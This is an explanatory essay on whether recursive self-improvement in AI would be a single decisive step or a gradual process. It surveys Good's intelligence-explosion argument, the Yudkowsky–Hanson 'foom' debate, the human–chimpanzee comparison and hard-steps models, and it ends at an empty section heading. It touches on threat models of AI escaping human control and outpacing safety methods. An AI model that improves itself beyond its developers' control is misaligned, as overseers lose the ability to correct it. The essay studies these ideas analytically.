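# Kwisatz Haderach Arguments: Is Recursive Self-Improvement a Single Hard Step or a Gradual Process of Learning?

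## The question and the terms it needs

A Kwisatz Haderach argument is an argument that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, depends on one missing capacity, usually the ability to improve one's own learning. People who hold the single-step view think a system either has this capacity or lacks it, and they expect the rest of intelligence to follow once some machine has it. On the gradual view, the capacity comes in degrees, present learning systems already have some of it, and more will come in much the same way.

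The name comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), in which an order of women, the Bene Gesserit, runs a human breeding programme over many generations, arranging births to collect particular genes. The order wants to produce the Kwisatz Haderach, a man whose mind can bridge space and time and who can draw on the memories of both his male and his female ancestors. He arrives a generation early, because a woman in the programme bears a son when her superiors had ordered a daughter, and the order never controls him. Herbert glossed the title as "the shortening of the way". Michael Weingrad notes in Jewish Review of Books' *Jews of Dune* that it resembles the Hebrew phrase *kefitzat haderech*. According to The Forward's *The secret Jewish history of ‘Dune’*, that phrase appears in the Talmud and in folklore as a term for magical travel. The root of its first word means to jump in modern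 Hebrew, but in the Talmud it means to contract, so the road itself shrinks and the traveller covers it on foot.

The image partly fits the single-step view, because one person has powers that everybody before him lacked. But those powers came from genes that the order had gathered a few at a time over thousands of years. An observer of the gene pool would have seen steady progress, while an observer of people would have seen little change until Paul Atreides. Much of the dispute about AI is over which of the two to watch. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022) also drew a darker parallel, in which the order bred for power alone and soon lost control of what it had made.

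According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the idea of a machine that improves itself stayed theoretical for over half a century, but companies such as Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence are now trying to build one.

### A student learns Spanish

*Learning* is a change in what a learner knows or can do that comes from experience, and a *learning algorithm* is the procedure that turns the experience into that change. A student of Spanish might spend her first month rereading word lists until they look familiar, picking up 20 words a night. After thirty nights she has learned 600 words, if she forgets none. Her learning algorithm is the rereading, which stays the same however many words she learns. A neural network's learning algorithm is its training procedure, and its skills are what it can do once trained.

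In the second month she covers the Spanish column and tests herself instead, and she picks up 30 words a night. This is *learning to learn*, also called meta-learning. The learning algorithm itself has improved, so she learns later words faster. Her vocabulary and her speed at gaining vocabulary are separate quantities, so a classmate could know more words than she does and still learn more slowly.

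Suppose she then spends some evenings studying research on memory to look for even better study methods. A better method can help her get through the research faster, so that she finds the next method sooner. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process like this, in which each improvement increases the capacity to make the next one. Switching to self-testing helped her learn Spanish faster, but that alone was not recursive, because it would not have made her better at finding study methods if she had never used it on the memory research.

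Let L be the number of words she learns in a night. With learning alone, L is constant and her vocabulary grows in a straight line. With learning to learn, L goes up. With recursive self-improvement, the amount L goes up each month depends on L itself, and her progress depends on how strong that effect is. L might go from 30 to 40, then to 43, and stay there because she can't memorize any more in a night. The process would still have been recursive, even though it ended early and gained her little.

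### How much of the work must the machine do?

Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, used ancestry to explain the word "recursive" in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). You ask who your parents are, then who their parents are, and so on. In recursive self-improvement, someone asks an AI to create a better AI, then asks the new AI to create its own successor. Zittrain added that each new AI might also revise the definition of "better", so after a few generations the systems could differ greatly from the first one.

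Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do by itself for the process to count as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, as quoted in the Harvard Gazette, reserves the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". On that definition, recursive self-improvement starts on a particular day, and the Hindustan Times article *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* accordingly refers to the "moment" that would begin it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term more broadly, for everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does most of it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses an intermediate definition, in which AI contributes to its own research and development and each better system contributes more, so "self" refers only to this feedback loop.

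So two people can agree on every fact about today's laboratories and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define the term differently. The definition that fits the student requires each gain to make the next one easier to get, and leaves open who does the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularized the term in his writing on "seed AI" (an AI built to understand and redesign itself), used a similar definition. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in his usage, the improvement has to increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks.

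Unlike the popular picture, this definition does not require a single program to rewrite its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through a combination of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The definition is also stricter than the popular picture, because AI doing a growing share of research labour does not by itself create a loop. For example, an AI might take over all of a laboratory's paperwork without the next model arriving any sooner.

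### Good's argument

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that people who wanted a machine with an adult's mind might do better to program a child's mind and educate it. He hoped that a child's brain had so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. In this proposal the machine gains nearly all its abilities by learning, and nobody has to redesign it once its education begins.

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a different argument, with three steps, in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most later arguments about self-improving machines derive from his.

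1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore surpass humans at it, and "could design even better machines".
3. The better machines could do the same in their turn. There would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

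The second step is fairly secure. If humans managed to build the machine, and the machine is better than humans at building machines, then it should be able to improve on their work. The conclusion depends on the third step, and "unquestionably" is too strong for it. The fact that each machine can build a better one doesn't establish how much better the new one will be. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than its parent, then after fifty generations the last machine is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. If the gain instead starts at 10 percent and halves with each generation, every machine still improves on its parent, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more capable than the first.

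Good's conclusion therefore needs a premise about the size of the gains. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that Chalmers assumes this thesis in his proof that repeated small improvements lead to superintelligence.

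Good's machine is already far beyond every human before it designs anything, so self-improvement comes after general intelligence and cannot be what produces it. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, keeps the same order. It names "one absolute prerequisite" for an explosion, that an AGI become smart enough to understand its own design, and then remarks that calling the system an AGI implicitly grants it that ability. This single-step claim about explosions does not support what a Kwisatz Haderach argument needs, which is that self-improvement is the missing step on the way to AGI. Some critics whom Yampolskiy cites go further and call this a kind of Catch-22, because if a system must be more than human before it can start improving itself, it cannot become more than human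 by improving itself.

Scientific American uses AlphaGo Zero to illustrate Good's idea. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the system in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned without human games by playing itself millions of times, and within days it could beat the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. This process is a loop, since a stronger player gives itself stronger games to learn from. But DeepMind's engineers wrote the procedure that turned games into skill, and that procedure did not change during training. AlphaGo Zero got much better at Go but not at redesigning how it learned, which Good's machine has to do.

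### Yampolskiy's three levels

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted self-changing software by how deep the change goes.

*Self-modification* alters a program without improving it. Computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code to evade detection software, but the underlying algorithm stays the same. The student would be doing something similar if she copied out her word list in a different colour.

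*Weak self-improvement* makes the program better at its job without changing its basic approach. Yampolskiy's examples include genetic algorithms, which generate variants of a solution, keep the ones that score best and repeat. He expects quick early gains from the "low-hanging fruit", then smaller and rarer ones. He also puts learning to learn at this level, citing Yudkowsky's term "non-recursive optimization", in which one part of the system optimises and a different part benefits.

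*Strong self-improvement* is the recursive kind. The system can replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, and can do so several times, with each version better than the last at producing its successor. On Yampolskiy's account, engineering a faster type of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself. When he wrote, he knew of no working software capable of strong self-improvement.

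Putting learning to learn on the weak level is defensible for a student who adopts one better method and stops, but less obviously right for a student who uses that method to improve the search for methods, which the meaning of "learning to learn" does not rule out. Yampolskiy's description of the strong level also has a problem. He writes that a true recursive self-improver is theorised to escape diminishing returns, with improvements that grow more substantial over time. If that is part of the definition, then a system that improved its own learning five times and then levelled off was never recursive, and the claim that recursive self-improvement leads to runaway growth is true by definition. Elsewhere in the same paper, he proposes classifying such software by the number of improvements it can achieve, from a single fundamental one upwards, and leaves open whether that number has a ceiling.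 The gradual view could adopt this scale of degrees unchanged.

### Four questions

When people argue about whether AGI awaits a self-improving machine, they are usually arguing about several things at once.

**Is the capacity all-or-nothing?** The capacity for self-improvement could be a discrete ingredient or a smooth scale. It could also be a quantity that rises smoothly but has a *threshold*, a value at which behaviour changes in kind. John von Neumann thought the complexity of machines was like this. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote of a "critical size" below which machines that build other machines can only produce simpler ones, and above which the process "can become explosive". Complexity itself has no gap at the critical size, so showing that self-improvement has a threshold does not show that it is a single ingredient.

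**Is it hard to obtain?** An all-or-nothing trait can be easy to obtain, and one that comes in degrees can take a hundred generations of breeding. People who hold the single-step view usually also believe the step is hard, since otherwise somebody would have taken it, but that difficulty needs separate evidence.

**Is it the last thing missing?** Two existing phrases help to separate this question from how hard the step is. People who speak of a "secret sauce" for intelligence expect the final piece before AGI to be a big one, according to the wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence*, but people who speak of a "missing gear" need not. There may also be no single last piece. The article in the Hindustan Times lists the specialist jobs that go into building a model today, including theory, systems engineering, finding new data and checking that the result is safe. An AI may be able to write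 all the code long before it can negotiate with the owner of an undigitised collection of scientific papers.

**Does having it cause runaway growth?** This question concerns the size of the gains and the speed of *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. *From AGI to ASI* claims only that the loop could lead to an "explosive" transition.

The strongest form of a Kwisatz Haderach argument is that the answer to all four questions is yes. But the answer can be yes to some and no to others, as an optimising compiler shows. This is a program that turns a programmer's code into a faster version that does the same thing, and it can be run on its own code. Yampolskiy supposes, with illustrative figures, that the first pass might make the compiler 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, and that after a few more rounds the gain would fall to zero. The total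 gain is about 24 percent. It stops there because the new compiler applies the same optimisations as the old one, only faster, and after a pass or two there is nothing left for them to improve.

A compiler's power to improve itself is more or less all-or-nothing, since a compiler either can or cannot process the language it is written in. The power is not hard to obtain, as programmers have for decades written compilers in the languages those compilers process. It is plainly not the last ability missing, because a compiler that has optimised itself is still a compiler and will never learn, for example, Spanish. The compiler improves briefly and then stops, with no runaway growth.

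Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suspects that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet and that today's language models lack. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that if getting from that core to superintelligence takes very little further research, takeoff would probably be extremely sharp "even without recursive self-improvement". Byrnes therefore thinks a piece is missing and expects an intelligence explosion, but the piece he has in mind is not the ability to improve one's own learning.

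## One core or many parts: the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate and the human example

Yudkowsky once gave self-improvement a much larger role than Byrnes does. He argued for it in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected that within weeks or hours an AI would go from unremarkable to far more capable than anything else in the world, which he called "foom." Most critics thought this was too fast, but Hanson objected mainly to the idea that it could happen inside one system while everyone else fell behind.

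The AI in this story begins as a seed AI, so its programmers don't have to write a finished mind. Yudkowsky compared a newly built AI to a baby. If it had to improve itself at that stage, it would stall almost at once, so the programmers use their own knowledge to improve it until it can make improvements that lead to more.

### Five layers

Yudkowsky started from the idea of an *optimisation process*, his term for anything that can hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Shuffling the parts of a car at random would almost never produce something that drives. Natural selection and human thought both produce things as unlikely as a working car, so he counted both as optimisation processes.

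He then asked how much earlier work goes into solving an ordinary problem, such as building a bridge, and sorted that work into five layers. He admitted that the boundaries between them were partly arbitrary.

| Layer | For a human | For an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object level | Building a bridge | Building a bridge |
| Knowledge | Knowing how gravity works | Knowing how gravity works |
| Metaknowledge | Science and mathematics, which are discoveries about how to discover | The same, learned or programmed |
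| Cognitive | The brain's own algorithms, mostly invisible to their owner | The AI's algorithms |
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain | The programmers, and later perhaps the AI itself |

The learning algorithm is part of the cognitive layer. The student of Spanish who switched to self-testing improved her metaknowledge, but her brain still formed memories the same way.

Yudkowsky argued that, until now, the processes doing the optimising have themselves stayed nearly fixed. Natural selection produced cats, whose anatomy is vastly more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection behind it, but cats don't change that cycle. Sexual reproduction is a rare exception, because mixing genes from different parents changed how selection itself worked. Humans invented science, which teaches people to think better, but the first person to work out Bayes's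 theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, still had an ordinary human brain afterwards. Progress could speed up, since one discovery leads to others, but the brains making the discoveries stayed much the same.

An AI could break this pattern. If you ask a capable AI to write a chess program, it uses its knowledge and algorithms without changing them. But suppose you ask it to improve on X, the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve its own memories. The top and bottom layers are now the same, so the AI can install the better algorithm in itself and benefit on every later task, including its next attempt to improve its memory.

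### Why the loop should stall or explode

Yudkowsky illustrated the effect with a bond. Suppose a $100 bond pays $10 a year. If you spend the interest, the total you have received is y = mt, where m is the yearly payment and t is the number of years, so you receive $300 over 30 years. If you instead put every payment into more bonds at the same rate, your holdings grow in proportion to their size. The equation becomes dy/dt = my, where y is now the value of the holdings and m the interest rate, and its solution is an exponential curve. After 30 years you have gained about $1,645. Yudkowsky used the example to explain why he didn't expect past trends to continue, since the future would contain a feedback loop that the past had lacked. He did not think anyone could forecast a real AI with an equation like this.

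Feedback can also have a threshold, and his example was a nuclear chain reaction. Let k be the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons will have about 400,000 after 10,000 generations if k is 1.0006, but two or three if k is 0.9994. The underlying physics is smooth, and the two values of k differ by only about a tenth of a percent.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI's progress either to peter out or to run away, depending on whether each improvement led to less or more than one further improvement of the same size. He could cite the optimising compiler as an example of the first outcome, along with EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that modified some of its own rules and then stopped making progress. He argued that a steady rise at a pace humans could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which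 he compared to flying through a keyhole.

Yudkowsky needed a reason to think that returns would not simply diminish, and he found one in human evolution. Selection on our ancestors' brains was roughly constant, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain also needed to be only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, not a hundred times. He concluded that better brains did not get steeply harder to find, at least up to the human level.

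This is decent evidence about how hard it is to find better brains when something outside the brain does the searching. But the threshold also depends on how much each better brain speeds up the search for the next one, and human ancestry is little evidence of that because our ancestors were not designing their children's brains. The keyhole is also wider than it looks if k can change along the way. A loop might begin above the threshold and drop below it once the easy improvements were gone, giving a burst and then a plateau. Yudkowsky saw this possibility and asked why the plateau should come at or before the human level rather than far beyond it. That is a fair challenge, but it is a reason to expect improvement to go far, not to expect it to happen quickly.

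Yudkowsky thought that to close the loop of self-improvement, an AI would have to understand the theory of AI as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. He expected this at around the time its design approached the human level. So even in 2008 he saw self-improvement as something a nearly general intelligence would be able to do, rather than as the step that would make a dull machine generally intelligent. He also listed ways an AI could jump in ability without it, such as sudden access to more computers. Brains in the human line grew about fivefold over some five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

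### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepted that improvements speed up other improvements. Economies are full of such loops, with dozens of factors each helping the others, and the usual result is steady exponential growth with a rare jump to a faster rate. He thought another jump, to a growth rate two or three orders of magnitude higher, was plausible within the next century, but he did not think one project would make that jump on its own.

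Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed making computer tools that would help his team make better computer tools, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the power of computers long before others did, and it was deliberately running a loop of self-improvement. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team radically productive, even at making tools. He concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky answered that the loop had not been recursive enough, because better tools did not improve the engineers' brains, which did most of the work.

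Hanson also tried to turn the five layers into a prediction. If changes to the upper layers matter most, they should coincide with the great accelerations of history. By his reckoning, the last three were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which raised the growth rate by similar factors. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but it is hard to believe that it caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict population or output, which may not track the quality of ideas. Farming mattered to him because it fed about a hundred times as many brains. Hanson then asked why, if changes to the upper layers had not caused past accelerations, anyone should expect the next such change to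 cause one. Yudkowsky's theory survived this exchange, but it lost most of the support it might have had from economic history.

Yudkowsky and Hanson's underlying disagreement was about what intelligence is made of. Hanson distinguished a system's *architecture*, its most important and least modular features, from its *content*, the many small pieces that people can add or swap separately. He suspected that AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and in AI research he saw "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts". Developers can share content, so the whole industry might grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead. To pull away, a project would need a long run of architectural insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that was nowhere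 near enough to take over the world.

Hanson made the point again in 2010 with New York. By one estimate, land in and around the city was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how the city is organised, which no one understands very deeply. Someone with a complete theory of cities could in principle design a far better one and make trillions. Nobody worries about this, because cities work by getting an enormous number of details right, and Hanson thought minds do too.

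Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program EURISKO that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and he hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. Yudkowsky thought almost none of what Cyc contained was knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before, while Cyc would be left with a little logic and arithmetic. Hanson answered that a person who heard random strings in place of words could not hold a conversation either.

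The AI that people later built does not fit either man's picture very well. Its abilities came mostly from general learning procedures applied to huge amounts of text, which counts against entering knowledge by hand but also shows how much content matters. Yudkowsky had doubted that AIs of different designs could share what they had learned, and pointed out that nobody could buy ready-made mental content. Today a developer can download a trained network and build on it. But Yudkowsky had also dismissed the idea of separate specialist AIs, which he compared to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs, and the leading systems have turned out to be generalists. He had also said it would count against him "to some degree" if programmers, rather than the AI itself, pushed it fairly smoothly up to average human ability, and language models have mostly developed that way.

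### Humans and chimpanzees

In the argument over Cyc, Yudkowsky wrote that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France" one after another, but you cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He used the chimpanzee to show how little Cyc's sentences amounted to, but it also represents his best evidence that a small change to a mind can make a vast difference.

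1. Humans and chimpanzees are very similar in their genes and in the gross anatomy of their brains.
2. Their achievements are not remotely similar. Humans have built nuclear power stations.
3. So a fairly small set of changes to an ape's brain produced an enormous gain in what its owners could do.
4. There are therefore places in the space of possible minds where a small change brings a huge gain, and people building AI might come upon one.

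Yudkowsky put the genetic similarity between humans and chimpanzees at 95 percent. *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025) puts it at about 98.6 percent where the two genomes line up, with a total difference of 44 million base pairs, the units of DNA. If mutations account for all of that difference, each lineage has had about 22 million since the two separated. Because most new mutations have no effect on survival, the percentage mainly measures how long ago the lineages separated, and we can't tell from it whether ten changes or ten thousand made the human mind. Anatomy is better evidence for the first premise, since human brains seem to have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains in different proportions.

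In 2008 Yudkowsky claimed only that the comparison "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, where a machine becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". He acknowledged that several million years allowed time for many adaptations, so the difference may be the sum of a cascade. The missing piece also could not literally be a gear, he noted, because all our ancestors were complete, working animals. If there was one decisive change, he thought an obvious candidate was reflection, the brain modelling or controlling itself. That would suit a Kwisatz Haderach argument. But his other candidate was a change in motivation that made our ancestors more curious, and he noted that this would not produce a matching jump in AI.

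In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky's dialogue from the same debate, a Believer claims that the new hominid brains will transform the world. A Skeptic answers that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing so, and that hominids sending low-bandwidth signals with their vocal cords are no reason for alarm. The dialogue is a good warning against inferring too much from a long period without major change, but it doesn't help us tell when such a period is about to end.

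Later writers made the claim much stronger. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* maintains that general intelligence is binary, so that a system either has it or lacks it. People with modern-sized brains hunted and gathered for many thousands of years before they built civilisations, so the essay distinguishes the moment when a mind acquires its core of general intelligence from the later moment when the core's effects show. In a new AI, the core might have little computing power and rarely be used, so an observer could easily miss it. The binary view is therefore consistent with almost any gradual record of achievement, which means that such a record can neither refute nor support it.

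### Was evolution looking for technology?

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more continuous takeoff, answered the chimpanzee argument in a 2018 essay. He wrote that chimpanzees are nearly useless because natural selection favoured leaving more descendants, not being useful. If it had favoured engineering skill, apes of chimpanzee-like intelligence might have been passable engineers, and the jump to humans would have looked much smaller. A trait that nobody is optimising can change very quickly while the trait under selection changes slowly. AI companies do optimise for usefulness, so he expected the usefulness of AI to rise smoothly.

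Yudkowsky commented on the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that evolution was not selecting for technology, but argued that this makes the human case more striking. Selection for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people produced a brain that could also handle nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which had existed before. Natural selection works by adding genes and had no time to add many, so it cannot have added a separate ability for each subject. He concluded that there must be a way to gain many abilities at once. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of humans' brain technology but far less than 10 percent of their impact.

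Christiano can grant that general ability exists and that a modest change to an ape brain produced it, and still hold that people looking for it deliberately would find partial versions along the way. Yudkowsky called that an argument from ignorance, because it dismisses the one case we can observe on the grounds that circumstances were different, then relies on an intuition that progress is smooth. He had a point about that intuition. But Christiano had reason to think the difference in circumstances matters, since companies pay for partial abilities, while natural selection did not favor partial progress toward building a power station.

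The two men disagreed partly about which abilities a partial intelligence would have. Yudkowsky conceded that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors, picks up many shallow patterns very quickly, which opens another route to some of the same skills. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already handle a wide range of problems, though he judged it less deeply general than a chimpanzee. Since then, language models have been useful at many levels of ability short of a human expert's, as you would expect from Christiano's argument. Some deeper kind of generality may still arrive, and more abruptly, but the chimpanzee comparison cannot settle that, because nobody was selecting apes for usefulness.

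### What culture explains

Another explanation of the human case is that individual brains improved gradually, while the amount people could pass on changed suddenly. Yudkowsky recalled Hanson making a similar reply, that humans had made a one-time gain by becoming able to accumulate knowledge through culture. The most detailed version of this argument is Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that outpaces the methods people use to keep it safe.

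Pope contrasts animals, which pass on their genes but almost nothing they learn, with humans, who can pass some of their learning to their children. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates twice a second, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters shared knowledge, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Brains had been improving smoothly all along, but this mattered little until people could accumulate what they learned.

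On this account, the human leap happened because evolution had left an enormous resource unused. Every animal went through billions of steps of learning, and the results were lost when it died. AI developers, by contrast, use most of their computing power to train one large model and relatively little to search over possible training methods. So Pope sees no similar billionfold gain for a future AI to unlock. He compares drawing lessons about AI from evolution to judging the safety of ordinary cars by the crash record of a company run by insane space clowns, who fitted landmines in place of hubcaps.

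The figures are illustrative. Nobody knows what fraction of a lifetime's learning survives in a culture, or whether one change in a brain has as much effect as one generation of selection. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* also calls part of Pope's account misleading about evolution, including the passage that treats genes as the only way animals pass information between generations. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn from their elders how to fish for termites and crack nuts. If other apes have a little culture, then humans gained a much greater capacity for it, and the leap came when the amount of knowledge surviving each generation, which had been rising gradually, passed the threshold at which the next generation could add to it.

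Pope's conclusion that evolution gives *no* evidence goes too far in any case. If civilisation had developed through millions of years of slow and steady gains, most people would see that as a reason to expect the same from AI, so the actual history must be some evidence against gradual gains from AI. That evidence is weaker once we have a specific explanation for the history that doesn't apply to AI.

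Someone who believes in a missing gear can still reply to the point about Paris that culture needs a brain that can receive it. Chimpanzees have lived with humans for years without learning to discuss geography. Some change to the brain must have made people able to learn so much from each other, and that would be a change to the learning algorithm, which seems to be what the single-step view requires. But a language model already learns from the writing of a large part of humanity before anyone uses it, so if learning from others was the missing gear, today's AI systems don't lack it.

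Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. It could come from AIs doing AI research, with progress speeding up sharply at about the point where they contribute more than humans, or from AIs that seek out new data to teach themselves a subject. Pope expects either to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly produce a learner many orders of magnitude faster than what came before.

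### Hard steps

Some theorists have also asked how improbable human intelligence was. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the evolution of intelligent life may have required several *hard steps*, each so unlikely that it would typically take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Most planets with life would never complete them all. Observers would appear only on the rare planets that did, so they would always find that every step had happened in their own past, however unlikely that was.

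Carter's model makes a surprising prediction about timing, which Hanson worked out further in the 1990s. Suppose *n* hard steps must happen in order on a planet that stays habitable for a time T. Step *i* happens at a constant rate λᵢ, with λᵢT far below one. The probability density for the steps happening at times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ is the product λ₁λ₂…λₙ multiplied by exponential factors very close to one, so it is almost the same for every possible set of times. If all the steps do happen, their dates therefore look like *n* points scattered at random along a line of length T. The average gap between steps is T/(*n* + 1), and so is the average gap between the last step and the end of habitability.

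If several hard steps all happen to be completed within a time limit, the average time each one took hardly depends on how hard it was. Hanson compares this to picking locks against the clock. Suppose you have one hour to open two locks by trial and error, and one takes ten hours on average and the other a hundred. You will almost certainly fail. But in the rare cases where you succeed, you will have spent an average of about 20 minutes on each lock, with about 20 minutes to spare.

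If T is five billion years for the Earth and humans appeared a billion years before the end, then *n* + 1 is about five, which implies around four hard steps. In the 2008 debate, Hanson cited fossil dates for the first cells, filaments of bacteria, complex cells, sexual reproduction and animals of 3.8, 3.5, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.6 billion years ago, respectively. The gaps range from 0.3 to 1.7 billion years. Random points on a line often have gaps like these, but many other processes would produce similar gaps, so the fit is little evidence about which of these events, if any, were hard.

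Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, proposed that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, humans appeared when they did because the environment became suitable for complex life in stages. Animals need a lot of oxygen, for instance, and the atmosphere held very little for most of Earth's history. Major innovations that seem to have happened only once need not have been improbable. Other lineages might have made the same advance and died out without leaving a trace, or the first to succeed might have filled the available niche.

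Neither model provides much evidence about whether AI development will involve a single step to intelligence. The models differ on whether human-level intelligence was a fluke, which matters for estimating how common it is in the universe. But a hard step in Carter's sense is one that random mutation and selection are unlikely to achieve in the time available, and engineers do not work by random mutation. They can also study a brain that already exists. Neither model addresses how much ability a step adds, which is the whole subject of the chimpanzee argument.

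The model does have one modest implication for the last stretch. Suppose that turning an ape into a human was a hard step that could not begin until there was an animal like our common ancestor with chimpanzees. With four hard steps in five billion years, the chance of this one taking five million years or less is about 1 in 250. So either the final stretch was not especially hard for natural selection, or the difficult part came much earlier, before there were apes. This somewhat eases the worry that luck had shortened the record Yudkowsky was relying on. It also makes the human change look easy to find, which weakens the case for expecting the missing step to be very hard.

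### One key insight

In a 2018 review, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI progress might unfold, considered the chimpanzee comparison among other arguments for expecting a discontinuity around the arrival of AGI. It measured a discontinuity by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. The group found none of the arguments convincing enough to raise its estimate of the probability much above the base rate of discontinuities in technology generally, which is very low, though it regarded the question as open.

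The argument in that review closest to a Kwisatz Haderach argument is the one from "one key insight". It holds that if AGI depends on a single discovery, ability should leap when somebody makes it. But a single idea can take effect gradually, because the first version of an invention is often poor and people then spend years finding out how to make it work at scale. A leap follows only if the first working version is much better than everything before it, and there have been few clear cases of that. The best known is nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram.

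Yudkowsky replied to this sort of reasoning in his 2021 comments on Christiano's essay. He noted that an almost critical pile existed an hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those prototypes were not planes that flew 80 percent slower. He also asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. Amazon is a weaker example than the reactor, because a slightly better shop can take most of the customers, so a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in sales and market value whether or not the technology jumped. Still, he is right that gradual progress in inventions doesn't guarantee that their effects will grow gradually.

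### The 2022 restatement

By this time, Yudkowsky's argument relied somewhat less on self-improvement. Looking back on the 2008 debate after AlphaGo Zero, he wrote that most of his case had been about what happens when a process of improvement starts to improve itself. But Go programs later went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human in about two years, just because researchers had improved and simplified the design. He concluded that something that looked like foom could happen without self-improvement.

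In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded, explained why he now talked less about recursive self-improvement. He still thought it was a correct argument for the important conclusion, which was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it left humans far behind, not that a seed AI was on its way. But over the previous decade it had come to seem that people could fumble their way to an AGI that could do drastic things before it had done much to improve itself.

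Christiano was puzzled by this. He expected AI to become good at AI research at about the same time as other skilled work, and he saw no reason for self-improvement to begin at one special moment. He argued that human research already builds on itself, so in Yudkowsky's terms k is above one well before takeoff, and we can estimate the speed of takeoff from how fast humans are improving AI now. Yudkowsky had once suggested that an AI might have something like a visual cortex for computer code and so be far better at programming than at anything else. Christiano noted that the AI systems that write code use much the same tools and style as human programmers.

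Soares answered that his expectations did not depend particularly on self-improvement. He argued that natural selection had pushed humans past some threshold, after which a process other than selection or self-improvement drove enormous gains, and he thought similar shocks could happen again. He guessed that he and Yudkowsky had previously conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other critical thresholds. He also thought self-improvement would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge, opaque neural network, so it might not matter until after the most dangerous period. When Christiano asked why he saw so many thresholds, Soares gave the example of science, where he expected that whatever let an AI do astrophysics as well as a human would also let it do biochemistry, unless someone deliberately prevented it. In this version of the argument, the missing capacity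 is generality, which an AI could have without ever changing its own learning algorithm.

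## Formal arguments for a threshold: self-description and universality

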